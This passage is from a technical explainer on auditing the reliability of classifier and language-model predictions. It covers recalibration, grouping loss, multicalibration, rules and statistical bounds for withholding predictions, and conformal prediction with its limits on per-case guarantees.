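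Berta and colleagues developed structured matrix scaling and quadratic scaling themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. Their benchmark also measures the quality of the probabilities for all classes, and they acknowledge that the ranking could differ if only the predicted class's probability were evaluated, which is the one that matters in most audits. In two-class problems, no method consistently improved the probabilities from older kinds of model for tabular data, such as random forests, and binning made them worse.

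*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) audits models of customer churn on one data set. On four of five models, isotonic regression was the best method tested. Temperature scaling failed on tree models trained with extra weight on the rarer class. This weighting had pushed the probabilities into two clusters, and changing the temperature can make both clusters more or less confident but can't shift them both towards the same class.

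With about 1,000 labelled cases, Platt scaling is a sensible first choice. With several thousand cases, isotonic regression is worth trying, and the auditor can compare the Brier scores of both methods on cases she didn't use to fit either one.

### One score, two error rates

Even a perfectly calibrated probability can be wrong for everyone who receives it. Suppose the high band contains two groups:

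| Group | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 570 | 3 | 0.5% |
| B | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Whole band | 600 | 12 | 2% |

After recalibration, the system assigns a 2% risk of error to all 600 cases. This is right on average, at least until the groups' shares change, but it is nearly four times the actual risk for group A and one-fifteenth of the actual risk for group B.

The cost of giving both groups the same number is the grouping loss. If the system states 2% for everyone, the Brier score in the high band is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If it stated each group's own rate, the score would be

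0.95 × 0.0053 × 0.9947 + 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.0155.

The difference, 0.0041, is the grouping loss. It is also the variance of the groups' error rates around 2%:

0.95 × (0.0053 − 0.02)² + 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.02)² = 0.0041.

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, gives a short general derivation. Let y be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let s be the stated risk. Let q be the true risk for a case given its inputs, and c the average of q over all cases with the same stated risk. Then

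E(y − s)² = E(s − c)² + E(c − q)² + E[q(1 − q)].

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the noise that no model with these inputs can remove. No other terms appear because y averages to q for any given input, and q averages to c for any given stated risk. Recalibration can remove the calibration loss by changing s, but it uses only the score, so it must treat A and B alike. Before recalibration, the classifier stated a 1% risk in the high band, which gave a calibration loss of only 0.0001. The grouping loss is about forty times larger, and ECE doesn't detect it.

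### Estimating the grouping loss

Nobody can observe the true risk of a single case, so an auditor can't compute the grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, found a way to estimate a lower bound:

1. Sort the labelled cases into bins by score, for instance 15 bins.
2. In each bin, use part of the cases to fit a decision tree that divides them into regions with different accuracies. For neural networks, the tree uses the features in the second-to-last layer.
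3. On the remaining cases, measure the accuracy in each region and compute its variance around the accuracy of the bin.
4. Subtract the variance that chance would produce, and the variance that arises because cases in one bin have slightly different scores.

The result is a lower bound because true risks may also vary within each region, which the tree doesn't capture. The correction for chance matters when regions are small. If the auditor had defined A and B in advance, the correction would reduce the estimate from 0.0041 to 0.0038. Group B's error rate is much less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 48%.

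Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and recalibration didn't reduce it. After isotonic regression, for example, a network called ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. Grouping loss also appeared on artificially corrupted images, but there was little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A language model for sorting questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data but no evidence of it on the five topics in that data.

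However, a bound close to zero doesn't prove that the grouping loss is small, because the tree may have missed the relevant regions. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a coin. A model may predict heads with 50% probability because the coin is fair or because it can't distinguish coins with opposite biases, and one toss of each coin isn't enough to determine which.

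Tossing each coin twice can distinguish a set of fair coins from a mix of biased ones. If all the coins are fair, both tosses come up heads 25% of the time. If half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, this happens (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of the time. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the coins' true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues prove that pairs of independent outcomes for the same input can be used to bound the gap between a model's probabilities and the true ones, without assuming anything about the form of the true ones. This could work for images that two experts label independently, but not for an outcome such as a patient's survival, which can be observed only once.

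### What grouping loss costs a decision

Grouping loss does no harm if every case would lead to the same decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculated when grouping loss matters. Suppose a clerk can check a prediction by hand, a check always finds any error, and an undetected error costs as much as ten checks. Checking is then worthwhile when the risk of error is above 10%.

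At a stated risk of 2%, the clerk accepts all 600 high-band predictions, and the 12 errors among them amount to a loss of 120 checks. A clerk who knew the groups would check the 30 cases in B and accept the predictions in A, including 3 errors, for a loss of 30 + 30 = 60 checks. The grouping loss is therefore 60 checks, or 0.1 checks per case.

The 2025 paper gives bounds on this cost that don't require knowing the groups. Let L be the cost of an error in checks, t = 1/L the threshold, c the calibrated risk and G the grouping loss at that score. If c is below t, the cost per case is at least

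L · (G − c(t − c)), or zero if this is negative,

and at most

(L/2) · (√(G + (t − c)²) − (t − c)).

For the high band, the bounds are 0.025 and 0.113 checks per case, or about 15 and 68 checks for all 600 cases. The true figure of 60 lies between them.

The closer the calibrated risk is to the threshold, the less grouping loss it takes to make decisions worse. If an error cost only as much as two checks, the threshold would be 50%, and the clerk would accept both groups with or without the extra information. If an error cost as much as 50 checks, the threshold would be 2%, which equals the stated risk. Accepting everything and checking everything would then each cost 600, whereas checking only B would cost 30 + 150 = 180.

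Miscalibration is easier to deal with because, if accuracy rises with the score, an auditor can correct for it by moving the threshold instead of the probabilities. But A and B have the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these formulas in 2025 with six pretrained language models on 14 hate-speech data sets, using 11 thresholds. Their estimate of how much miscalibration worsened decisions explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved them. ECE predicted this improvement very poorly. Their estimate of how much grouping loss worsened decisions explained about half of the variation in the gain from further training, compared with at most a tenth for ECE, the Brier score or AUROC.

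Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other four recalibration methods in this test, including more elaborate ones. Methods that could use the text itself did even better. One of them trained boosted decision trees on the text's features and the model's output, but it took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Recalibrating separately in each region that the grouping-loss estimate had found took less computing time than the trees, but the improvement was smaller.

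Recalibrating each region separately also requires enough cases in each one. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) explains that smaller groups tend to have lower grouping loss but higher calibration loss, because each group's frequency is estimated from fewer observations.

### Multicalibration

Recalibrating groups one at a time works if they don't overlap. But a patient may be a woman, over 60 and from a rural area, so a correction for women also changes the probabilities of some patients over 60. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Among the members of each listed group who receive a given probability, the outcome must occur at close to that rate, with larger gaps allowed where there are few such members.

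The basic algorithm repeatedly checks and corrects:

1. Look for a group and a stated probability where the observed frequency differs by more than a set tolerance.
2. If there is one, shift the probability for those cases to the observed frequency.
3. Repeat until no such gap remains.

Correcting one group can create a gap in another, but the process still ends because every correction lowers the average squared error by the share of cases it affects times the square of the gap. Raising group B's stated risk from 2% to 30%, for example, lowers the error over all 1,000 cases by 0.03 × 0.28², or about 0.0024. The squared error can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections above a minimum size are possible. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) uses a similar argument for a related algorithm. Its analysis also uses a separate part of the data for each check, because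 an auditor who keeps searching the same cases will eventually find gaps that are due to chance.

Multicalibration therefore needs a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε³ when the list of groups may lengthen as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε², so halving the error takes eight times as many cases for multicalibration and four times as many for ordinary calibration. With a fixed number of groups, the rate for multicalibration is also 1/ε², but small groups still require large audit sets. To estimate group B's error rate to within 5 points, an auditor would need about 320 cases from B. Since B makes up 3% of the audit set, the full set would need nearly 11,000 cases.

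The list of groups can be far too long to check one by one, such as when it includes every group that a small decision tree can define. In that case, the algorithm trains a model to search for violations. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the difficulty then depends on the complexity of the rules this model can learn. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating the multicalibration error of a given predictor can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated one. An auditor may therefore be able to confirm a violation in a particular group but not to certify that there are none.

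These checks are still needed when a classifier has been trained to do well on its worst group. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) prove in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* that a predictor optimised for the worst of several populations can still be much better calibrated for some than for others.

Multicalibration also covers only groups that someone can name or a program can compute from the recorded data. Suppose group B consists of scans from a faulty machine. If the file lists the machine, the auditor can add that machine's scans as a group. If the fault leaves a visible pattern in the images, a decision tree on the network's features may find it. But if neither the file nor the image contains any trace of the fault, no algorithm can tell A from B, however many cases it has. Making the groups smaller doesn't help, and calibration for each individual is impossible without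 further assumptions. To separate A from B, the hospital would have to record which machine made each scan.

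## Deciding when to withhold a prediction

Once an auditor has estimated each prediction's probability of error, she can decide which predictions the system should issue and which it should withhold. The best decision depends on how harmful an error would be compared with having no prediction. If nobody can quantify these harms, she can instead set a maximum error rate for the issued predictions, but then she has to show that the system stays below it.

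### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction costs L, withholding a prediction costs c, and a right prediction costs nothing. If a prediction has probability q of being wrong, issuing it costs qL on average and withholding it costs c. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

q > c/L.

C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1970. Applying it to every case minimises total expected loss, as long as the decision on one case doesn't change the losses for another.

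If an undetected error is as bad for the clerk as ten checks, the threshold is an error rate of 1/10. The system should therefore issue predictions in the high band (2% errors) and send those in the middle (12.7%) and low (50%) bands to the clerk. The table compares this policy with the alternatives for the 1,000 audit cases.

| Withheld cases | Checks | Errors issued | Total cost, in checks |
|---|---|---|---|
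| None | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Low band | 100 | 50 | 600 |
| Low and middle bands | 400 | 12 | 520 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The rule fails if q is miscalibrated. The classifier's stated confidences of 99%, 95% and 80% imply error risks of 1%, 5% and 20%. With these figures, the system would also issue the predictions in the middle band, and the total cost would be 600 instead of 520. If the classifier were underconfident, the system would send the clerk too many cases.

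A well-calibrated score can still lead to bad decisions because it can rank cases badly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that if a perfectly calibrated system issues only answers with at least 80% confidence, at most 20% of them will be wrong on average, but it may still issue many wrong answers and withhold many right ones.

### A guaranteed error rate among accepted cases

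It is often hard to quantify how much worse a wrong prediction is than a withheld one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Their method instead lets the user choose a maximum error rate, then looks for a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted cases below that maximum.

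The high band has 12 errors in 600 cases, or 2%, but its true error rate could be higher. To find an upper bound, the auditor looks for the error rate b at which 12 or fewer errors in 600 cases would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(600, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)^(600 − j) = 0.05, summed over j = 0, …, 12.

The solution, about 3.2%, is a one-sided 95% upper bound, often called a Clopper–Pearson bound. It is valid if the auditor fixed the threshold before looking at the answers.

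If she tried ten thresholds and kept the best, each of the ten bounds had up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one was too low could be as high as 50%. To correct for this, she can divide the 5% by ten, so that each bound holds with 99.5% confidence. This raises the bound for the high band to about 4%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to limit the number of thresholds they test. They start in the middle of the sorted scores, move to a looser threshold if the error bound is below the target and a stricter one if it isn't, and repeat. With 1,000 cases this takes ten steps, so they divide the permitted failure probability by ten. In their proof, they treat the thresholds as fixed, but each one depends on the results of earlier steps. The correction is still safe if the true error rate never falls as the threshold loosens, but this may not hold for a poor score.

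Learn then Test, a framework by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, includes a procedure that avoids both problems. The auditor lists the thresholds in advance, tests them from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. She needs no correction for testing several thresholds, because she can make a false claim only if the first threshold that is truly too loose passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. For a maximum error rate of 5%, the high band passes with its bound of 3.2%. The high and middle bands together fail, because their observed error rate is already 5.6%. However, a very strict first threshold may accept too few cases to pass, which ends the search at once.

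Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy. They used about 5,000 images to choose thresholds at 99.9% confidence and another 5,000 to test them.

| Target error rate | Error rate on test images | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The error rates stayed below the targets, but the published bounds look too low for 99.9% confidence. At the 1% target, the threshold accepted about 3,900 of the images used to choose it, with 31 errors. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.99%, but its formula, with the correction for 13 steps, gives about 1.5%. A correctly calculated threshold would therefore have accepted fewer images.

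### How many cases a claim needs

An auditor who wants to claim an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence needs 299 cases if she finds no errors. If the true rate were 1%, the model would be right on all n cases with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If she finds one error, she needs 473 cases, and if she finds none but has tried ten thresholds, she needs 528.

These figures count only accepted cases. At an acceptance rate of 60%, she needs about 500 labelled cases to get 299 accepted ones. The test is also hard to pass, since even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the claim allows, gets through 299 accepted cases without an error only 22% of the time.

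*Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* tries to limit the share of accepted predictions that are unstable, rather than wrong, and counts a prediction as unstable if it changes by more than 2 points. It had only about 100 cases for choosing a threshold, and no threshold could guarantee a limit of 5% or 10%. With a limit of 15%, the system accepted 16% of the test cases, and with a limit of 30% it accepted 89%. The paper mentions no correction for searching over thresholds, so its stated 95% confidence is probably too high.

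### Issuing a set or an interval instead

Split conformal prediction doesn't withhold anything. It replaces the single answer with an interval or a set of answers, which is wider when the model's errors are larger. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the steps for numerical predictions:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
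2. On the remaining n cases, compute the residuals, here the absolute differences between prediction and truth.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the residual with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new case, issue the prediction plus or minus this residual.

With 99 calibration residuals and 90% coverage, the rank is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If the 90th smallest residual is 2.4 degrees, a forecast of 21 degrees becomes an interval from 18.6 to 23.4 degrees.

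The proof's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it, but it usually fails if the source changes after calibration. Under exchangeability, the new case's unknown residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when combined with the 99 calibration residuals, if there are no ties. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new residual is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model has large residuals and so produces wide intervals.

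The same argument explains the n + 1 in the third step. With eight calibration cases, the required rank for 90% coverage is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth residual, so the interval must be infinitely wide. A finite interval with 90% coverage requires at least nine cases.

For a classifier, the auditor can replace the residual with 1 minus the classifier's probability for the true class. If the chosen value is 0.75, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.25. For example, a classifier that gives 0.6 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "horse" outputs the set {dog, cat}.

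### What the guarantees average over

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over both new cases and possible calibration samples. Once the auditor has drawn her 99 cases, the coverage of her intervals is fixed and may be above or below 90%. An exact calculation shows that it is below 85% for about one sample in twenty. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) quotes a general formula that gives a weaker guarantee here, only 78% coverage with 95% confidence.

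If the auditor wants to be 95% confident that her own sample gives at least 90% coverage, she can take the 95th smallest residual instead of the 90th. This works for split conformal prediction, but Bian and Barber prove that full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both fitting and calibration, offers no comparable guarantee without further assumptions.

Average coverage over new cases can hide serious failures within groups. Barber and colleagues note that intervals can have 95% coverage overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they cover older patients often enough. In the running example, the classifier is right 90% of the time, so a set that contains only the predicted class has 90% coverage overall, but its coverage in the low band is 50%.

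Coverage over all cases also doesn't guarantee the same coverage among the cases a user accepts. Suppose the classifier's sets contain the true class in 90% of 1,000 cases, and the user accepts the answer in the 600 cases where the set contains only one class. If the larger sets always contain the true class, all 100 misses are among those 600, and the error rate among accepted answers is 16.7%.

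The same gap appears in guarantees about withholding. Conformal risk control, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends the rank argument to other kinds of loss, such as issuing a wrong answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses it to limit the share of *all* cases that receive a wrong answer. For a limit α and n calibration cases, Chen and Li round (n + 1)α down to an integer j and set the threshold so that at most j − 1 wrong calibration answers pass.

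With 1,000 cases and a limit of 2%, j is 20, so the accepted cases may include up to 19 errors. The auditor can accept the high band, which has 12 errors, and about 60 cases from the middle band. Those 19 errors are 1.9% of all cases but 2.9% of the accepted ones. The gap between the two rates grows as the system accepts fewer cases, and a system that accepted only ten answers, all wrong, would still meet the limit.

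| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound | Errors as a share of accepted cases | Future accepted cases, at the chosen threshold; it may fail for 5% of audit samples |
| Split conformal prediction | Sets or intervals that miss, as a share of all cases | Future cases and calibration samples |
| Conformal risk control, as Chen and Li use it | Issued errors as a share of all cases | Future cases and calibration samples |

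Chen and Li's results show how much the error rate among issued answers can exceed the error rate across all problems. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems within about 4,000 tokens. On 300 problems from Omni-MATH, the harder of their two test collections, the model answered 29.3% correctly and 30.3% wrongly, and gave no usable answer to the rest. With wrong answers limited to 6.5% of all problems, the system issued wrong answers to 5.8% and right ones to 16.7%. It met the limit, but 26% of the answers it issued were wrong.

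Attempts to certify the error rate among issued answers succeeded in only 3 of 72 combinations of model, token limit and target on Omni-MATH, all with a target of 30%.

### Controlling errors among accepted language model answers

In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) sought a less strict guarantee for accepted answers than a binomial bound. The error rate among accepted answers is at most α exactly when the average of (error − α) × accepted is at most zero, where "error" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and "accepted" is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. When this quantity is summed over the calibration cases, each accepted right answer lowers the sum by α and each accepted wrong answer raises it by 1 − α. They choose the loosest threshold at which the sum is −1 or less, a margin meant to allow for the new case.

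With α = 5%, the sum for the high band is 12 − 0.05 × 600 = −18. For the high and middle bands together it is 50 − 0.05 × 900 = 5, so the threshold lies in the middle band, at about 820 accepted cases. A single binomial bound at 95% confidence would allow only about 700 accepted cases. In experiments on four question-answering benchmarks, the error rates stayed below their targets, and LEC accepted 9% more answers on TriviaQA than methods based on confidence bounds.

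However, LEC's guarantee is false. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with LEC, gives an exact counterexample. With 25 calibration cases and a target of 20%, the true error rate among accepted cases is 20.8%. As the threshold loosens, the sum can rise above −1 and later fall below it again by chance, so choosing the loosest threshold that passes favours thresholds that pass by luck. A limit on errors over all cases doesn't have this problem, because accepting more answers can never reduce the number of errors issued.

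The repaired method starts from a strict threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then loosens it slightly. Suppose that, with α = 10%, those data show the average of (error − α) × accepted is at most −0.048 at the strict threshold. If the method may accept up to h more of 1,000 calibration cases, a new case falls in that extra range with probability at most h/1,001. Each such case contributes at most 0.9, so the average rises by at most 0.9h/1,001. It stays below zero if this rise is less than 0.048, so h can be at most 53. The guarantee is an average over the final calibration samples and new cases, and there is also a 5% chance that the starting threshold was less safe than it seemed.

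The next table compares the two methods at a target of 20%. Each cell gives the acceptance rate, then the error rate among accepted answers.

| Questions and model | LEC | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

Even where LEC exceeded its target, it stayed close, so the flaw may be small in practice, but an auditor can't report LEC's limit as guaranteed. The repaired method is valid but withholds far more answers than it has to. Learn then Test accepted more answers than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so it is the better default. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) instead offers a guarantee that holds only as the number of calibration cases grows without limit.

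Researchers have applied the same idea to language models that grade other models' answers. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a limit, such as 5%, on the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with human preferences. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a Clopper–Pearson bound and tries a second mode of evaluation on uncertain cases before abstaining. Using both modes led to more accepted verdicts than using one, and the observed error rate did not exceed the target in any configuration tested.

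Developers can also try to train a model to withhold answers by penalising wrong ones, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. But Chen and Li found that the penalty interferes with learning when the model has a limited number of tokens. A weak model can avoid the penalty by running out of tokens before it answers, and then it gets less practice at finding right answers.

On the easier collection of problems, training with a penalty for wrong answers as large as the reward for right ones gave 29.4% right and 10.2% wrong answers. Training with only the reward, then using a threshold to decide which answers to withhold, gave 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong. Each setting had only one training run with the penalty, but the result suggests that it is better to train the model to solve problems first and decide what to withhold afterwards.

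### Who handles the withheld cases

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss c to withholding, but whoever takes over a withheld case can also be wrong. If the clerk gets a share h of these cases wrong, the loss from withholding is c + hL, and the threshold rises to c/L + h. With h = 4%, the threshold is 14% instead of 10%, and the system should now issue predictions for the middle band. The total loss is then equivalent to 640 checks, compared with 680 if the clerk handles that band too. The auditor has to measure h specifically on withheld cases, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people.

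If the clerk has time to check only 100 of the 1,000 cases, the system has to issue the predictions in the middle band even though their risk is above the threshold. A second model can handle some of the doubtful cases. One version of LEC passes doubtful questions to another model and withholds an answer only if that model is uncertain too. The auditor then has to test the two thresholds together, because the questions that reach the second model are not typical.

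A single threshold can withhold far more predictions from some groups than from others. This happened when RelAI's density check was applied to multiple sclerosis patients from cities and rural areas. In the security ratings data, organisations with low scores are harder to predict and have fewer applicable checks. A reliability threshold may therefore withhold advice most often from the organisations with the weakest security.

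Giving people prediction sets can also affect groups unequally, as Jesse Cresswell and colleagues showed in work that Wang, Aniri and colleagues cite. For each group, the auditor should report the acceptance rate, the error rate among accepted predictions, and how often the withheld predictions would have been right.

An auditor can also use the last of these figures to detect deliberate abuse. Rabanser showed that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high. For example, a lender could make a model report low confidence for applicants from one district and then refuse to decide their cases. If the withheld predictions for that district have a stated confidence of 60% but are right 95% of the time, the uncertainty is artificial, or at least badly calibrated. But the auditor can discover this only if her labelled cases include enough applicants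 from the district and the lender gives her the same model that it uses on applicants. Rabanser's proposed defence therefore combines a calibration audit with a cryptographic proof of which model produced the predictions.

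## What can be guaranteed for one single case

A patient wants to know whether a prediction is reliable for her, not only on average over a group she belongs to. The direct test would be to collect many cases with exactly her measurements and count the errors, but the data rarely contain even one such case. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 combinations of answers, and a precisely recorded measurement such as weight almost never repeats.

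The outcome of a single case is weak evidence of whether the stated confidence was accurate. Suppose a classifier states 80% confidence. If its prediction is right, the true rate of correct predictions could be 80%, but it could also be 60% or 99%. A wrong prediction wouldn't rule out 80% either, since that rate implies a 20% chance of error. To measure the true rate to within 5 percentage points, an auditor would need about 250 cases with the same input.

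Without further assumptions, the auditor can't give a useful range, such as 75% to 85%, for the true probability that a single prediction is right. If no input is repeated, the data can't distinguish a population where every prediction has an 80% chance of being right from one where 80% of the predictions are certain to be right and 20% are certain to be wrong. In the second population, each true probability is either 0 or 1, so valid ranges must include 1 for nearly all the right predictions and 0 for nearly all the wrong ones, but the auditor can't tell from the data which are which. For the ranges to contain the true probability 95% of the time, at least three quarters of them must run from 0 to 1.

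### Why conditional coverage needs assumptions

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which means that a 90% prediction interval contains the true value with 90% probability on average over all inputs. It does not guarantee conditional coverage, which would require 90% probability at each particular input.

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) illustrates with a simple case how much marginal coverage can differ from coverage at a given x. Suppose x and y are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, so x is useless for predicting y. The smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs (x, y) is a disc with a radius of 2.15. An auditor who used this disc to predict y would give an interval of ±2.15 at x = 0, where the coverage is 97%, and ±0.78 at x = 2, where it is 56%. Beyond x = 2.15 the interval would be empty. The marginal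 coverage is exactly 90%, but an interval of ±1.64 would have had 90% coverage at every x.

In that example, the auditor could find the better interval because she knew the distribution. Vovk (2012, *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*) and Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution. If a method has 90% conditional coverage at almost every input, whatever the distribution, then its interval is infinitely long with a probability of at least 90% at almost every input that has probability zero on its own. At these inputs, a classifier's prediction set must include each class with a probability of at least 90%, so with ten classes it contains at least nine on average.

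The proof uses a region so small that the sample probably misses it. Suppose a method predicts prices from 1,000 cases and is claimed to have 90% conditional coverage.

1. Choose a region of inputs that contains 1/100,000 of the probability. All 1,000 cases miss it with a probability of about 99%.
2. Suppose that, for inputs in this region, the method gives an interval at most $10 wide in 20% of samples.
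3. Now imagine a second population that differs only inside the region, where prices are spread evenly over a range of $10,000. The two populations produce the same sample 99% of the time, so the method still gives a narrow interval in at least 19% of samples.
4. In the second population, an interval $10 wide contains at most 0.1% of the prices in the region. The method therefore misses about 19% of the time there, although 90% coverage allows only 10%.

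The argument works for any finite width and for any share of samples above 10%, because the region can be smaller and the prices more spread out. Only infinitely long intervals avoid the contradiction. A method can exactly meet the requirement by ignoring the data and giving the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

Step 1 fails if a single input has a positive probability, because every region around that input then has at least that probability. As Vovk points out, the auditor can instead use the cases with exactly that input and ignore the rest. But she needs many such cases to get a narrow interval.

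A doctor may reasonably object that the second population is unrealistic, because blood pressure doesn't suddenly become unpredictable for people who weigh between 70.001 and 70.002 kilograms. But ruling out such jumps is an assumption about the data. Lei and Wasserman show that, if the distribution is smooth enough, conditional coverage can get arbitrarily close to the target as the sample grows. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise, intervals with exact conditional coverage exist even for finite samples. Intervals for individuals can therefore be valid despite the impossibility result, but only under assumptions the auditor has to make about the data.

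### Every group above a given size

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. One obvious method is to use intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage. They miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in one group containing 10% of the population, the miss rate in that group would be at most 5%.

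This makes the intervals much wider. The table shows the half-width for normally distributed errors with constant spread, and the smallest number of calibration cases for which split conformal prediction gives a finite interval.

| Smallest group with 95% coverage | Marginal coverage required | Half-width, in standard deviations | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 1.96 | 19 |
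| 50% | 97.5% | 2.24 | 39 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 2.81 | 199 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 3.48 | 1,999 |

Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this one if no single input has positive probability. For the normal errors in the table, their lower bound on the average width equals the widths shown. Protecting every group of 10% therefore makes the intervals at least 43% wider.

The guarantee requires such wide intervals because "every group" includes not only familiar groups, such as women or people over 60, but also groups nobody would think of, such as the 10% of patients whose outcomes will turn out to be furthest from their predictions. In a finite population where no two patients have identical measurements, a list of those patients' measurements defines that group exactly. The intervals must therefore cover 95% of the most extreme 10% of outcomes, so they can miss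 only 0.5% of all outcomes. The proof extends this argument to an infinite population by replacing the population with a huge finite sample from it, which a method that uses far fewer cases cannot distinguish from the original.

### Coverage over chosen groups and neighbourhoods

A patient probably wants to know how reliable predictions are for people like her, not for such an arbitrary group. Such guarantees are possible if someone specifies what "like her" means. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several of these partial ways around the impossibility, including coverage by group, by true class, and under a chosen weighting of the inputs.

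If groups don't overlap, the auditor can calibrate each one separately. Vovk tested this on a collection of e-mails with a target miss rate of 5%. With a single calibration for all messages, the prediction sets missed the true class for 9.1% of spam but only 3.6% of legitimate e-mail, on average over eight random splits. Vovk then calibrated the two classes separately, comparing each new message only with spam calibration messages when deciding whether to include "spam" in its set, and only with legitimate ones when deciding whether to include "legitimate". The miss rates became 5.15% for spam and 5.10% for legitimate e-mail.

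Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and guarantee coverage in each cell. This works because a cell has positive probability, so it can contain many cases even if no exact input repeats. Smaller cells bring the guarantee closer to conditional coverage but leave fewer cases in each.

Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases. Group B, which has a 30% error rate, contains only 30 audit cases. For 90% coverage, split conformal prediction would set B's cut-off at the third-largest of its 30 values, so a few unusual cases could greatly change the size of the prediction sets.

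But groups often overlap. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. For 95% coverage, the interval needs a half-width of 8 mmHg for women, 12 for people over 60 and 10 for people in rural areas. Barber and colleagues would use the largest of these, 12 mmHg, for a woman over 60 in a rural area. Each group then gets at least 95% coverage, but usually more than necessary.

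The same method can protect neighbourhoods, such as every ball of similar patients that contains at least 10% of the population. But if there are n cases in total and each has at least 2n + 1 continuous measurements, protecting all large enough balls requires intervals as wide as protecting all large enough groups. The proof requires the guarantee to hold for all exchangeable data, not only independent cases. With 1,000 cases, the threshold is 2,001 measurements. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, so the auditor would have to measure similarity with far fewer numbers to get narrower intervals.

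Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a more precise method for overlapping groups. They start from the fact that conditional coverage of 1 − α at almost every input is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (covered − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the true value and 0 otherwise. The function f gives each input a weight. If f is 1 for every input, the equation requires marginal coverage. If f is 1 for women and 0 for men, it requires the right coverage among women. A weight that decreases with distance from a chosen patient requires the right coverage in her neighbourhood. No useful method can satisfy the equation for every f, but the auditor can choose a limited set of functions in advance. Multicalibration puts a similar requirement on probabilities.

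For groups, their method replaces the single cut-off of split conformal prediction with a sum of amounts, one for each group that the case belongs to. It fits these amounts together using quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average. With n calibration cases and m groups, the coverage in a group G is at least 1 − α and at most

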